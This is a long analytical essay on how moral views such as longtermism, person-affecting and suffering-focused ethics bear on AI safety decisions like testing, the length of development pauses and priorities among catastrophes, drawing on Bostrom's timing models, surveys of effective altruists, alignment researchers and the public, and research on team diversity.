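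A candidate's aims matter less under closer supervision. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* gave fellows eight weeks to work on their own projects under an experienced mentor. A fellow could do useful research on AI conflict without deciding how much happiness counts.

A board could learn more about a director from a hard case than from the label she gives her moral views. It could ask what she would do about a project that reduced suffering only by making a mostly happy future less likely, and whether she would tell her funders and partners before supporting it.

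## Which decisions change with moral views

The people who steer AI safety decide practical questions, such as which research to fund, whether a new system needs more testing, and how hard to push for slower development. Few will ever vote on whether humanity should settle space. People with very different moral views would agree on some of these practical questions. Where they would disagree, the dispute is often about what will happen.

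### Research and testing

Someone whose only moral belief is that killing is wrong wants an AI system tested before release to find out whether it might kill people. A longtermist wants this too, and someone focused on reducing suffering would add tests for failures worse than death. All three have reason to fund the testing.

They may still disagree about what to do with the results. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models a developer who has built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and doesn't know how likely it is to kill everyone. The developer thinks risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent are equally plausible, which averages out at 50 percent. The system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of killing everyone. Leaving aside any improvements made before the test, one pass would lower the developer's estimate from 50 percent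 to about 20, and one fail would raise it to about 80. After a pass, a developer who would accept a 25 percent risk launches, while one who would accept only 1 percent keeps working.

Safety research can also encourage people to take risks. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than is rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A technique that cuts the risk from 30 percent to 10 percent might persuade a company to launch when it would otherwise have waited. A longtermist funder might therefore care more than others about who gets the technique, though she would still want somebody to invent it.

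### What a year of delay costs

The pace of development divides moral views much more sharply. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive. If safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, every year of waiting would cost millions of people a much longer life. A simple calculation shows how much safety the year would have to buy. It assumes that:

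- only people alive now count, and they count equally;
- a successful launch ends nearly all deaths, and a failed one kills everyone;
- the delay affects nothing except the risk from AI and the number of people who die waiting.

Let *p* be the risk of launching now and *c* the cut in that risk from a year's delay. A person's chance of surviving is then

launch now: 1 − *p*

launch in a year: 0.9925 × (1 − *p* + *c*)

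The delay is worthwhile if *c* is more than about 0.75 percent of (1 − *p*). That threshold is about 0.75 percentage points when the risk is low, 0.68 points when it is 10 percent, and 0.38 points when it is 50 percent. It falls as the risk rises because the people who die waiting would have had less chance of benefiting from the launch.

A longtermist would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades loses almost none of the future's potential value, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts future lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one in a billion. He also noted that a utilitarian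 who counts only existing people would have to balance safety against speed.

In practice, a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk from AI is too small to justify a year's delay, because other dangers continue during that year. Toby Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 3 percent per century, or about 0.03 percent a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that danger, a longtermist should want the delay to cut the risk from AI by at least about 0.03 percentage points.

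Medical forecasts matter too. If AI would add only 20 years to each life and a launch now has a 10 percent risk of failure, the 62 million people who die during a one-year delay would lose 1.1 billion years of life in expectation. But the delay also postpones any catastrophe, and *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* estimates that benefit in dollars. A 10 percent chance of giving everyone one more year adds about 0.8 billion years of life in expectation, which offsets most of the loss. If people have 40 years left on average without AI, reducing the risk by about 0.06 percentage points is then enough to justify the delay.

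| View and forecast, with a 10 percent risk from AI | Smallest cut that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Only people alive now count; AI ends most deaths | 0.7 percentage points |
| Only people alive now count; AI adds 20 years to each life | 0.06 percentage points |
| Longtermism; pandemics add 0.03 percent a year | 0.03 percentage points |
| Longtermism; no other dangers | 0.0000001 percentage points |

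The first two rows use the same moral view and differ only in a belief about medicine. That belief changes the answer more than tenfold and brings Daniel, the hypothetical board member who cares about people alive now, close to his longtermist colleagues.

Even in the first row, Daniel wouldn't want to launch immediately if safety work were going well. If that work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year would cut the risk from 10 percent to 9, which is enough to justify a year's wait for everyone in the table. Daniel would want to launch after about three years, when the risk was down to about 7 percent. A longtermist using the third row would wait about 33 years, until it was about 0.3 percent. They could therefore work together to secure a short pause and then disagree strongly about ending it.

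### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky heart surgery, because everyone alive will die eventually without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. Launching immediately raises life expectancy if

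(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This allows a risk of up to 97 percent. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

The choice between launching now and never launching ignores what people could learn by waiting. In Bostrom's next model, the wait that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

best wait = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

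Here *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best plan is to launch immediately. The table shows how the answer varies if safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. The last row is a recalculation with a different death rate.

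| Assumptions | Initial risk 20 percent | Initial risk 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years of life count for less (3 percent a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after AI is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| The same, and people are moderately risk-averse | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| Basic model, but 0.75 percent of people die each year | 11 years | 20 years |

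Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at 2.5 percent because that matches an average of 40 years left to live. But people don't die at a constant rate, and the current rate is less than a third of his figure. A rate of 0.75 percent is much more accurate for the next few years, though it is too low for a long wait because people now alive will die faster as they age. Using it lengthens the recommended wait before launch from months to about a decade. The case for launching quickly therefore depends heavily on the assumed death rate, which is not a moral question.

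Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time before anyone can build the system from any pause afterwards. He expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers can study the real system, to stay fast for perhaps another year, and then to slow down. He therefore suggests developing the capability quickly and being ready to pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. A longtermist could welcome the late pause and still object to hurrying beforehand.

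Bostrom also says a pause could backfire by coming too early, pushing the work into secret military programmes, or becoming permanent. These are predictions about politics, and a longtermist should worry about them as much as anyone. He says the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Consent and risk aversion

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence launch that might kill everyone. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the paper lets a utilitarian planner decide on the operation without consulting the patient. A count of healthy years also leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that analysing the trade-offs can inform a decision, whoever ought to make it.

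That is a fair defence of the analysis, but consent would still matter a lot to anyone acting on it. Bostrom finds that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. If the old outvoted the young, they would expose unwilling people to a risk of death. Delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it, including dying patients who would willingly accept the risk. But in ordinary morality, killing someone is usually worse than failing to hurry a cure, which favours delay unless the risk is very small.

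Age doesn't determine what people want, either. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström writes that he is 58 and that he finds the case for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. He fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he and Bostrom disagree at least partly about the size of the risk.

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. This lengthens the best wait in the earlier table by one or two years. It captures how one person might feel about her own death, but no adjustment to individual lifespans can represent the special aversion many people have to everyone dying at once.

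Even a little concern for future generations changes the timing considerably. A commenter reran the basic model for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With an initial risk of 20 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait would reduce the risk from about 19 percent to 6 percent, and people could still expect about 1,000 years of life. Making this sacrifice would hardly require strong longtermism, since a parent who wanted grandchildren might make it too.

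Bostrom's models also treat death as the worst thing that can happen. One commenter feared that powerful people would align AI with their own wishes and keep everyone else in servitude forever. If this has a 10 percent chance of happening, and 1,400 years of servitude are as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97 percent to 77 percent. With the same 10 percent chance, if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, launching is worse than never launching even with no risk of extinction.

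Delay isn't automatically better on a suffering-focused view, since people and animals suffer in the meantime. Another commenter, who holds such a view, thought civilisation's present disorder made launching AI even less appealing. Someone with the same values who expected the disorder to get worse might draw the opposite conclusion.

### If 1 percent of people survive

For people who count only existing lives, a disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity is almost as bad as extinction. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97 percent of people. A commenter thought almost everyone would find it monstrous to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The commenter considered the gamble with extinction even worse, because it might leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading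 to interpret the model as showing that such a risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers are the same.

The distinction matters when a funder has to choose, for example, between two projects with the same cost. One makes AI-designed pathogens harder to use, which lowers the chance of a plague that kills 99 percent of people by 0.1 percentage points. The other lowers the chance that an AI system kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, the first saves an expected 7.9 million lives and the second saves 800,000. Daniel would choose the first, and a funder with ordinary moral views probably would too, unless they thought extinction was far worse than the deaths it involves.

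For a longtermist, the choice depends on whether the plague's survivors would rebuild. Assuming 10 trillion people could live in the future, she should prefer the project against extinction only if she thinks the survivors have a better than 90 percent chance of rebuilding. Below that, preventing the plague protects more future people, in expectation, as well as more people now. Two longtermists could therefore vote differently on the grant, one of them with Daniel, because they disagree about how well survivors could farm after a collapse.

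A suffering-focused funder would also ask what kind of society the survivors of a collapse would build. Whether she thinks extinction is worse than collapse depends on which version of the suffering-focused view she holds.

### What safe AI should do

Once AI is safe, someone has to decide what to use it for. On a person-affecting view, the obvious use is to give people now alive longer and better lives. Under ordinary morality, they should also share the benefits fairly. One of Bostrom's commenters asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours even though no one else would live longer, so an average alone is a poor guide to policy.

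A longtermist who wants many happy future people would put safety first, because failure would lose all of them, but might want to hurry once people have dealt with the danger. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that our supercluster of galaxies has 10 trillion stars and that an average star could support 10 billion people. On those figures, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion possible lives.

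Other longtermists would first want to think carefully about where humanity was going. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the claim that, without serious and coordinated effort, only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. A great future could still be likely if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but planes are common because designers aimed at flight.

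If people's moral views converged, they might aim at the best future in similar ways. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask how likely future decision-makers are to avoid all major moral mistakes, want to act well and be able to do so. They also ask how close groups with very different views could get to the best future through compromise and trade if people agree only partly.

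The comparison with flight has a weakness, because everyone can see whether a plane has left the ground, but two people could disagree about whether a mostly happy future with some terrible suffering was a success. More evidence about that future wouldn't necessarily settle their disagreement.

Trade looks more promising between person-affecting and longtermist groups than between either of them and a suffering-focused group. On Bostrom's figures, everyone now alive could live around a single star, leaving longtermists almost the whole supercluster, so both groups could get nearly everything they want. A suffering-focused group would gain little from a few galaxies of its own, because it cares about victims in everyone else's. It would need the other groups to accept an enforceable rule against causing severe suffering anywhere. It would also be vulnerable to groups that threatened to create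 suffering unless they got their way.

### AI systems that may be sentient

Factual uncertainty is greatest about whether AI systems have feelings. If a company runs 10 million copies of a system, and there is a 1 percent chance that the copies are sentient and distressed by their work, the expected number of distressed minds is 100,000. Anyone who gives moral weight to non-human feelings has reason to support a cheap precaution that would prevent this distress. Someone who rejects the precaution may disagree only about the probability, and think it is one in a billion.

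Moral views differ on whether to create such systems. On a narrow person-affecting view, nobody has a duty to create happy AI systems, although a system could have claims once it exists. A suffering-focused person would probably want to avoid creating minds that might suffer until researchers understood them better. A longtermist who cares about total happiness might eventually want to create as many happy minds as possible. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10¹³ lives, or 10²⁹ if simulated minds count, so a belief about consciousness can multiply the stakes by 10¹⁶.

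That belief also affects the case against letting AI replace people. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that the usual appeal to existential risk isn't strictly utilitarian. A utilitarian case for delay needs further premises, for example that the AI systems would have no morally important consciousness or would suffer immensely. A strict utilitarian who expected them to flourish might regret human extinction less. Daniel, like nearly everyone else, would object to being killed whatever the AI systems felt afterwards. The ordinary moral view may therefore be a more reliable protection against extinction than strict utilitarianism.

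### When one person holds several views

When a director is unsure which moral view is right, MacAskill's hedging formula tends to favour whichever view assigns the largest numbers to outcomes. A moral parliament avoids this by giving each view seats and having the delegates vote or bargain. Bostrom thinks the person-affecting view might be one caucus in such a parliament. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a Moral Parliament Tool for modelling how to divide resources when people are uncertain about values.

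The voting rule can change which option a parliament chooses. Suppose that four of ten delegates want to launch superintelligence at once, with a two-year pause as their second choice. Another four want a 30-year pause, with the two-year pause second. The last two want the two-year pause, with the 30-year pause second. In a Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, the two-year pause wins with 12 points, against 10 for the 30-year pause and 8 for launching. Under ranked-choice voting, the two-year pause is eliminated because it has the fewest first choices. Its two votes go to the 30-year pause, which wins by six votes to four.

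The result also depends on the weights. Delegates who want to launch win under ranked-choice voting if they take enough seats from longtermists to hold six of the ten. They need seven to win the Borda count outright, because it rewards an option that many delegates can tolerate. A director who uses such a tool should therefore choose the voting rule before seeing the results.

The parliament's results still depend on factual assumptions. In an example about animal welfare, Rethink Priorities found that the shrimp project won under both a Borda count and ranked-choice voting, but warned that this result depended on contentious assumptions about the probability of sentience, the size of each project's effects and how good or bad different animals' lives can be. A parliament on AI welfare would need similar estimates, with even less evidence to base them on.

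### Where agreement remains

A funder and colleagues with different moral views can all support safety testing, a pause of a year or two when the risk is near 10 percent, and cheap precautions for AI systems, provided they expect the measures to work. Their values matter more in deciding when a pause should end, how to rank extinction against other disasters, and which new minds to create.

| Decision | Ordinary morality | Person-affecting view | Longtermism | Suffering-focused ethics | Belief that could change the answer |
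|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research and testing | Support | Support | Support | Support, worst failures first | Whether the work lowers the risk |
| Pace of development | Delay unless the risk is very small | Short delay | Long delay while the risk keeps falling | Delay if it makes terrible futures less likely | How fast safety improves and how much AI extends life |
| Death of 99 percent or of all | Prevent both; extinction may be specially bad | Nearly equal | Extinction far worse if survivors would recover | Varies with the version held | Whether survivors would rebuild |
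| Uses of safe AI | Health and fair shares | Long, good lives for people now | A large and flourishing future | Prevent severe suffering everywhere | What AI can achieve |
| AI systems that may be sentient | Avoid cruelty; people first | Protect those that exist | Potentially enormous value or loss | Avoid creating minds that may suffer | Whether the systems can feel |

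## What AI safety workers and the public say they value

Daniel would end a pause in AI development after about three years, and his longtermist colleague would end it after about 33. This difference matters only if AI safety organisations employ both kinds of people. Surveys show roughly whether they do, and how much people in the field differ from the public they hope to protect.

### Two surveys from 2024

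AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on two surveys the company ran in 2024, one of about 125 alignment researchers and the other of about 250 effective altruists who didn't work on technical alignment. AE Studio, which does some alignment research itself, found nearly all the participants by posting on two web forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response.

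Part of the questionnaire measured compassion (care for the vulnerable, and fairness), liberty (personal freedom and resistance to government control) and traditionalism (respect for authority, loyalty and social norms). Both the effective altruists and the researchers scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism. The effective altruists scored higher on compassion and the researchers scored higher on liberty, though liberty scores varied a lot within both groups. These differences are statistically significant but not necessarily large.

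About 55 percent of the researchers and 80 percent of the effective altruists called themselves politically progressive. Only four researchers (about 3 percent) and two effective altruists (about 1 percent) called themselves conservative. A policy team recruited from either group would probably have nobody who could explain from experience why a conservative minister might dislike its proposals.

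How much researchers value liberty may also affect what they want governments to do. More than 60 percent of them supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", and when AE Studio trained a statistical model to predict who agreed, the liberty score was the most useful predictor. But the statement combines two policies, and someone who values liberty might accept slower development and still oppose a pause. The level of support also depends on who counts as a researcher, since a reader who explored the data found support of around 55 percent among those who had published a paper and 75 percent among those who hadn't.

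Other readers criticised the survey itself. One gave up partway because they found it long and some questions badly phrased, and suspected that those who finished were mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75 percent had done it for more than a year. Participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic and many smaller organisations. Another reader took part so that AI Safety Camp, a research training programme that needed money, could receive the $40. This reader wasn't sure they had done enough to count as an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp was the most popular charity in the alignment survey, so others may have had the same motive.

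### How longtermist effective altruists are

About a quarter of the effective altruists in the 2024 survey agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. Respondents expected more than 40 percent of the community to agree. Most thought AI risk was a "somewhat promising" cause but expected others to call it "very promising".

AE Studio suggested that people may judge the community's opinions by where its money goes. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy gave existential risk more weight than the participants did. If that explanation is right, the people who steer the work had noticeably different priorities from ordinary members, and we could learn little about the funders' values from a survey of those members.

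A larger survey, Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found much stronger support for AI work. Among about 1,850 responses, AI risk tied with global health as the highest-rated cause, and about 70 percent of respondents called each a top or near-top priority. One likely reason for the difference is that AE Studio excluded technical alignment workers from its effective altruist sample, which removed many of the people most likely to favour AI work. The questions also differed. Pedersen and Moss asked how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, whereas AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, and a person can think a small new field is promising without wanting to give it most of the resources.

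Pedersen and Moss also asked whether effects on the very long-term future are "the most important consideration when it comes to doing good", which is close to strong longtermism. The average answer was neutral because some respondents agreed and others disagreed. Since so many people put AI at or near the top, a fair number of them probably support AI work without accepting strong longtermism, as Daniel does.

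Members who described themselves as highly engaged wanted 39 percent of resources to go to longtermist causes, while less engaged members wanted 30 percent. For causes that help people in the near term, the highly engaged wanted 30 percent and the less engaged 46 percent. Directors of organisations within the movement are presumably among the highly engaged, so they may also be more longtermist than other members. Even so, the highly engaged would have given most resources to causes they didn't class as longtermist.

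The label also hides Daniel's view, because the survey's longtermist category explicitly included global catastrophic risks, so he would have put money for preventing extinction there. A reader asked why AI risk should count as longtermist when many people expect it to matter within ten years. The survey team replied that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category. This is weak evidence, because the category was the obvious place to put AI. The team also replied that people who agreed with the statement about the very long-term future tended to rate AI higher, which is better evidence.

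### Moral theories and what they predict

Effective altruists have been much more likely than philosophers to call themselves consequentialists. In the *EA Survey 2019 Series* (Dullaghan 2019), the last of the surveys that Cremer cited as signs of uniformity, 80.7 percent of respondents identified with consequentialism, most of them with its utilitarian form. In PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, from 2009, 220 of 931 philosophers (23.6 percent) did.

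*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes a newer survey of about 2,000 philosophers, conducted in 2020. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 30.6 percent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, including people who also chose another theory, and 21.4 percent chose consequentialism alone. PhilPeople warns against comparing these results directly with those of 2009, because the two surveys covered different populations.

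About a third of the philosophers gave some other answer, such as that they were undecided, while Dullaghan's respondents had four ready-made options. A fairer comparison includes only the philosophers who settled on a single theory. In 2020, 32 percent of them chose consequentialism (21.4 out of 66.2 percent), still far below the 81 percent of Dullaghan's respondents.

When a reader asked what the four options meant, Dullaghan declined to say how respondents had understood them. He also warned that nobody knows the true make-up of the movement, and that his survey mostly reached people who follow its media. His sample included people working on every cause, so the 81 percent figure isn't specific to AI safety workers.

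A moral label is also a weak guide to what someone would do. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 63 percent would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, about twice the share who leaned towards consequentialism. Yet only 22 percent would push a man off a bridge to save the same five people. An employer who knew that a candidate wasn't a consequentialist therefore couldn't assume she would refuse to sacrifice one person to save several. Her choice would depend on how she had to do it.

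### Disagreement about suffering

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to show compassion to all sentient beings, more recently polled 14 researchers and then readers of the EA Forum, who cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements. The scale ran from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement).

One statement was that, at the margin, work on s-risks in AI is more important than work on existential risks. Readers leaned against it, averaging −1.2, and researchers leaned towards it, averaging +1.2. A commenter counted about five panel members who worked mainly on animals or digital minds and at least two others with a strong interest in suffering, and CaML accepted that the panel was unusual. The result therefore doesn't show that alignment researchers in general care more about s-risks.

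The statement was also about where the next dollar would do the most good, which depends on more than values. Only 3 of 73 readers thought that s-risk research was on track, and one participant complained that there were few workable research directions. Someone who cared most about suffering could therefore have wanted the dollar to go elsewhere.

Readers disagreed most about whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Those who said yes tended to compare the community's concern with the amount of suffering involved, while those who said no compared it with what most people think, so two people equally concerned about animals could have voted on opposite sides. When CaML first published the polls, one reader said their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined its terms.

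The readers agreed most on compassion. When CaML asked whether developers should give AI systems compassion, alongside honesty and helpfulness, 89 percent said yes. One of the few who disagreed thought compassion was ill-defined and could be very paternalistic. Even a board whose members all approved of compassion might disagree about whether an AI system should overrule a patient for her own good.

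### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

The public mostly thinks extinction would be bad, but not for the reason that matters most to longtermists. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people as the second best, and one that kills everyone as the worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked those participants whether the step from no deaths to 80 percent was worse than the step from 80 percent to 100, or the reverse.

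People who focus on the deaths should judge the first step worse, because it kills four times as many people, while those who focus on humanity's future should judge the second step worse. The same considerations apply to the grantmaker's choice between preventing a plague and preventing extinction. Someone who judges the second step worse regards extinction as uniquely bad.

Schubert and colleagues put different versions of the question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and two of the versions to 196 Oxford students. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

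| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% | |
| People can't have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% | |
| Catastrophe kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | |
| Catastrophe kills people, but any survivors' descendants have a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

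The zebra and childlessness versions gave participants fewer human victims to think about, and more participants then focused on the loss of the species (though the American increase for childlessness could be due to chance). This suggests that sympathy for victims partly explains the low figures in the top row. The reminder also raised the figures, which means that many people had not been thinking about the distant future when they first answered.

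The bottom row comes closest to separating moral from factual disagreement. Everyone in that version received the same description of the future, so differing forecasts should matter much less. About a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans still thought the first 80 percent of deaths were the greater loss. Some may not have believed in the utopia, but others presumably gave little weight to people who would never be born.

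Schubert and colleagues also asked 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk, who consistently found extinction uniquely bad. They seem to differ morally from the public, but some of the gap may come from different expectations about the future. In a separate American sample, people thought on average that the future would be roughly as good as the present, and those who expected a better one thought extinction worse. A longtermist who hopes for billions of years of flourishing is therefore partly making a prediction that most people don't share.

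### A priority, but not the top one

People's answers also depend on whether they have to compare extinction with anything else. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in the United States and China. In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. The median participant thought the world spent 2 percent of its income on reducing that risk and should spend 11 percent.

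Another American sample ranked eight social issues and, on average, placed extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. They disagreed more about where to put extinction than about any other issue, so some evidently placed it near the top. The result was different when Coleman and colleagues asked a third group to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and other issues such as healthcare and transport. On average, that group slightly favoured preventing extinction.

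The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction would be bad were that it would destroy all human progress, that it would fail our duty to protect future generations, and that the victims would suffer. The second reason supports Toby Ord's suggestion that people can care about later generations without a theory about how many there will be. But about a quarter of participants thought extinction within a century would be neither good nor bad, and between 6 and 9 percent thought it would be good, so an adviser can't assume that every voter wants humanity to survive.

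### How much of the disagreement is moral

The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, close to the 6 percent median in a survey of 80 extinction-risk experts that Coleman and colleagues cite. The Chinese median was 15 percent. The public therefore doesn't seem to think extinction less likely than experts do, so better evidence about the risk may not bring the two sides together. These estimates cover extinction from any cause, though, so the two sides could still disagree widely about the risk from AI.

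The two sides differ more over how high a priority such a risk should be. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the very highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. The American figure is six times the median American estimate of how likely extinction is, and three times Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI.

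The surveys support Alexander and Yglesias's view that people don't need longtermism to want extinction prevented. But most people would probably reject the further claim that AI should come before healthcare and poverty, even if they accepted the forecast.

The 30 percent threshold depends on factual beliefs as well as moral ones. A person might set it high because she thinks governments would waste the money, or because she thinks they could end poverty quickly. In one sample, 92 percent thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but that doesn't establish how much a given sum would achieve.

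People may not use the threshold to set their priorities, either. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to deserve top priority. These participants then set a lower threshold for human extinction, with a median of 9.5 percent against 20 percent in the other half. But they gave almost the same answers as the other half when choosing between preventing extinction and spending on current problems. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply probabilities by stakes didn't change people's priorities.

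An advocate might therefore persuade a voter about the odds or the stakes without changing what the voter wants the government to do. Coleman and colleagues tested only brief exercises, and months of public debate might have more effect. But their results are a reason not to assume that people will adopt the field's priorities once they understand its reasoning.

Among effective altruists, moral and factual views are harder to separate. Pedersen and Moss found that people who gave AI a high priority were more likely to be longtermists, more willing to risk having no impact, more likely to think that most of the future's value will lie in digital minds, and less inclined to defer to mainstream experts. Only longtermism is clearly a moral view. Deference is mostly a question of whom to believe, and the view about digital minds combines a forecast with a judgement about what has value. Any of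 these differences could lead two members of a grant committee to disagree about AI.

### The people who steer

About 22 people in AE Studio's alignment sample, or 18 percent, said they led or helped to lead an organisation. Even if they had been chosen at random, an estimate that half of leaders held some moral view would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. AE Studio didn't choose them at random, and a person who helps to run a three-person group counts the same as the director of a major laboratory. The only difference AE Studio highlighted between leaders and other researchers was that the leaders were much more optimistic by temperament.

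Surveys aimed at senior people are even smaller. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* had 25 respondents from a meeting on the effective altruism community's needs, and seven from a shorter version sent to other organisations. It asked about funding, skills and the value of new hires. In groups this small, colleagues may be able to guess who said what, so a director might hesitate to admit doubting her funder's moral views. She may also misjudge what her funder wants to hear, since effective altruists have overestimated how longtermist their peers are.

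Even frank answers to general questions about her values would be a poor guide to her decisions. If she agreed that compassion or the far future is important, we still wouldn't know how she would divide $30 million among preventing extinction, preventing vast suffering and repairing hospital software.

Researchers could give every grantmaker at the main AI safety funders the same three proposals, with the same forecasts of what each would achieve, and ask them to divide the money. Then they could ask the grantmakers to divide it again using their own forecasts. If the first answers were similar and the second varied widely, most of the disagreement would be factual. If the first answers already differed, the grantmakers would be disagreeing about values or about how much risk to take. Few people hold these jobs, so a determined researcher could approach nearly all of them.

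## What research on teams says about shared values

Researchers could learn how every grantmaker would divide a budget and still not know whether like-minded grantmakers do better work than mixed ones. Economists and psychologists have studied this question in other settings, including removal crews, Wikipedia editors and volunteers choosing between job candidates. Some found that diversity helps a team, and others found that it hurts. In a 2024 meta-analysis of hundreds of studies, Wallrich and colleagues found that the average links between diversity and performance were positive but very small. These averages can hide important differences, because a team whose members have different knowledge is very unlike one whose members have different goals.

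### What agreement buys and what it costs

In *Culture Clash*, the economist Van den Steen (2010) modelled corporate culture as shared beliefs and values, and worked out what a company gains and loses by having more of it.

Most of the effects are good. A manager who shares an employee's outlook expects him to choose what she would have chosen, so she delegates more and monitors less. He works harder because he believes in the plan, and both are more satisfied. They also coordinate faster, communicate more and waste less time lobbying each other. Communication suffers when values differ. For example, the board of the grant officer described earlier couldn't take her figures at face value because she was biased towards large grants.

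The drawback is that like-minded people experiment less and collect less information. For example, suppose a team must choose between two research agendas, only one of which will work. The right choice is worth 100 points and the wrong one nothing, and a pilot study would reveal which agenda works. The team's leader is 90 percent sure of the first agenda. She expects 90 points if she picks it without a pilot and 100 if she runs the pilot first, so the pilot is worth 10 points to her. A colleague who agrees with her also values it at 10.

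Suppose she instead works with someone who is 90 percent sure of the second agenda. He expects her choice to earn only 10 points, so the pilot is worth 90 points to him. If it takes 20 points' worth of effort, the like-minded pair will skip it, but he will happily do it himself. Each expects the result to support their own view, and the team finds out who is right.

This works because the two disagree about a fact. If he agreed that the first agenda was the best way to prevent extinction but cared more about preventing suffering, he would have little reason to run the pilot, because it wouldn't change the leader's mind. He might still investigate side effects that she had ignored, but people have the strongest incentive to gather evidence when it can settle their dispute.

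Van den Steen applies the model to mergers. If two companies are each uniform internally but differ from each other, the model predicts that the merged company will delegate less, monitor more and experiment more. An AI safety organisation that took over a team with a different outlook might see the same changes, but real teams may not behave as the model predicts.

### What the removal teams disagreed about

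Karen Jehn, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale studied work teams at a relocation company in *Why Differences Make a Difference* (1999). They distinguished between differences in what people know, in social categories such as age and sex, and in goals and values. They surveyed employees about their knowledge and values, then compared the answers with performance data and supervisors' assessments of service and on-time delivery (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1999).

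Teams whose members knew different things tended to perform better, because they argued more about how to do the work. Differences in knowledge helped more when members had similar values. When members' values differed, they had more personal conflict, were less satisfied, and were less willing to stay. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary, diversity of goals and values is potentially the most damaging kind, and a team that doesn't agree on them can accomplish little. A team that accepts a common goal can handle its other problems more easily, because each member knows that the others have the same intentions.

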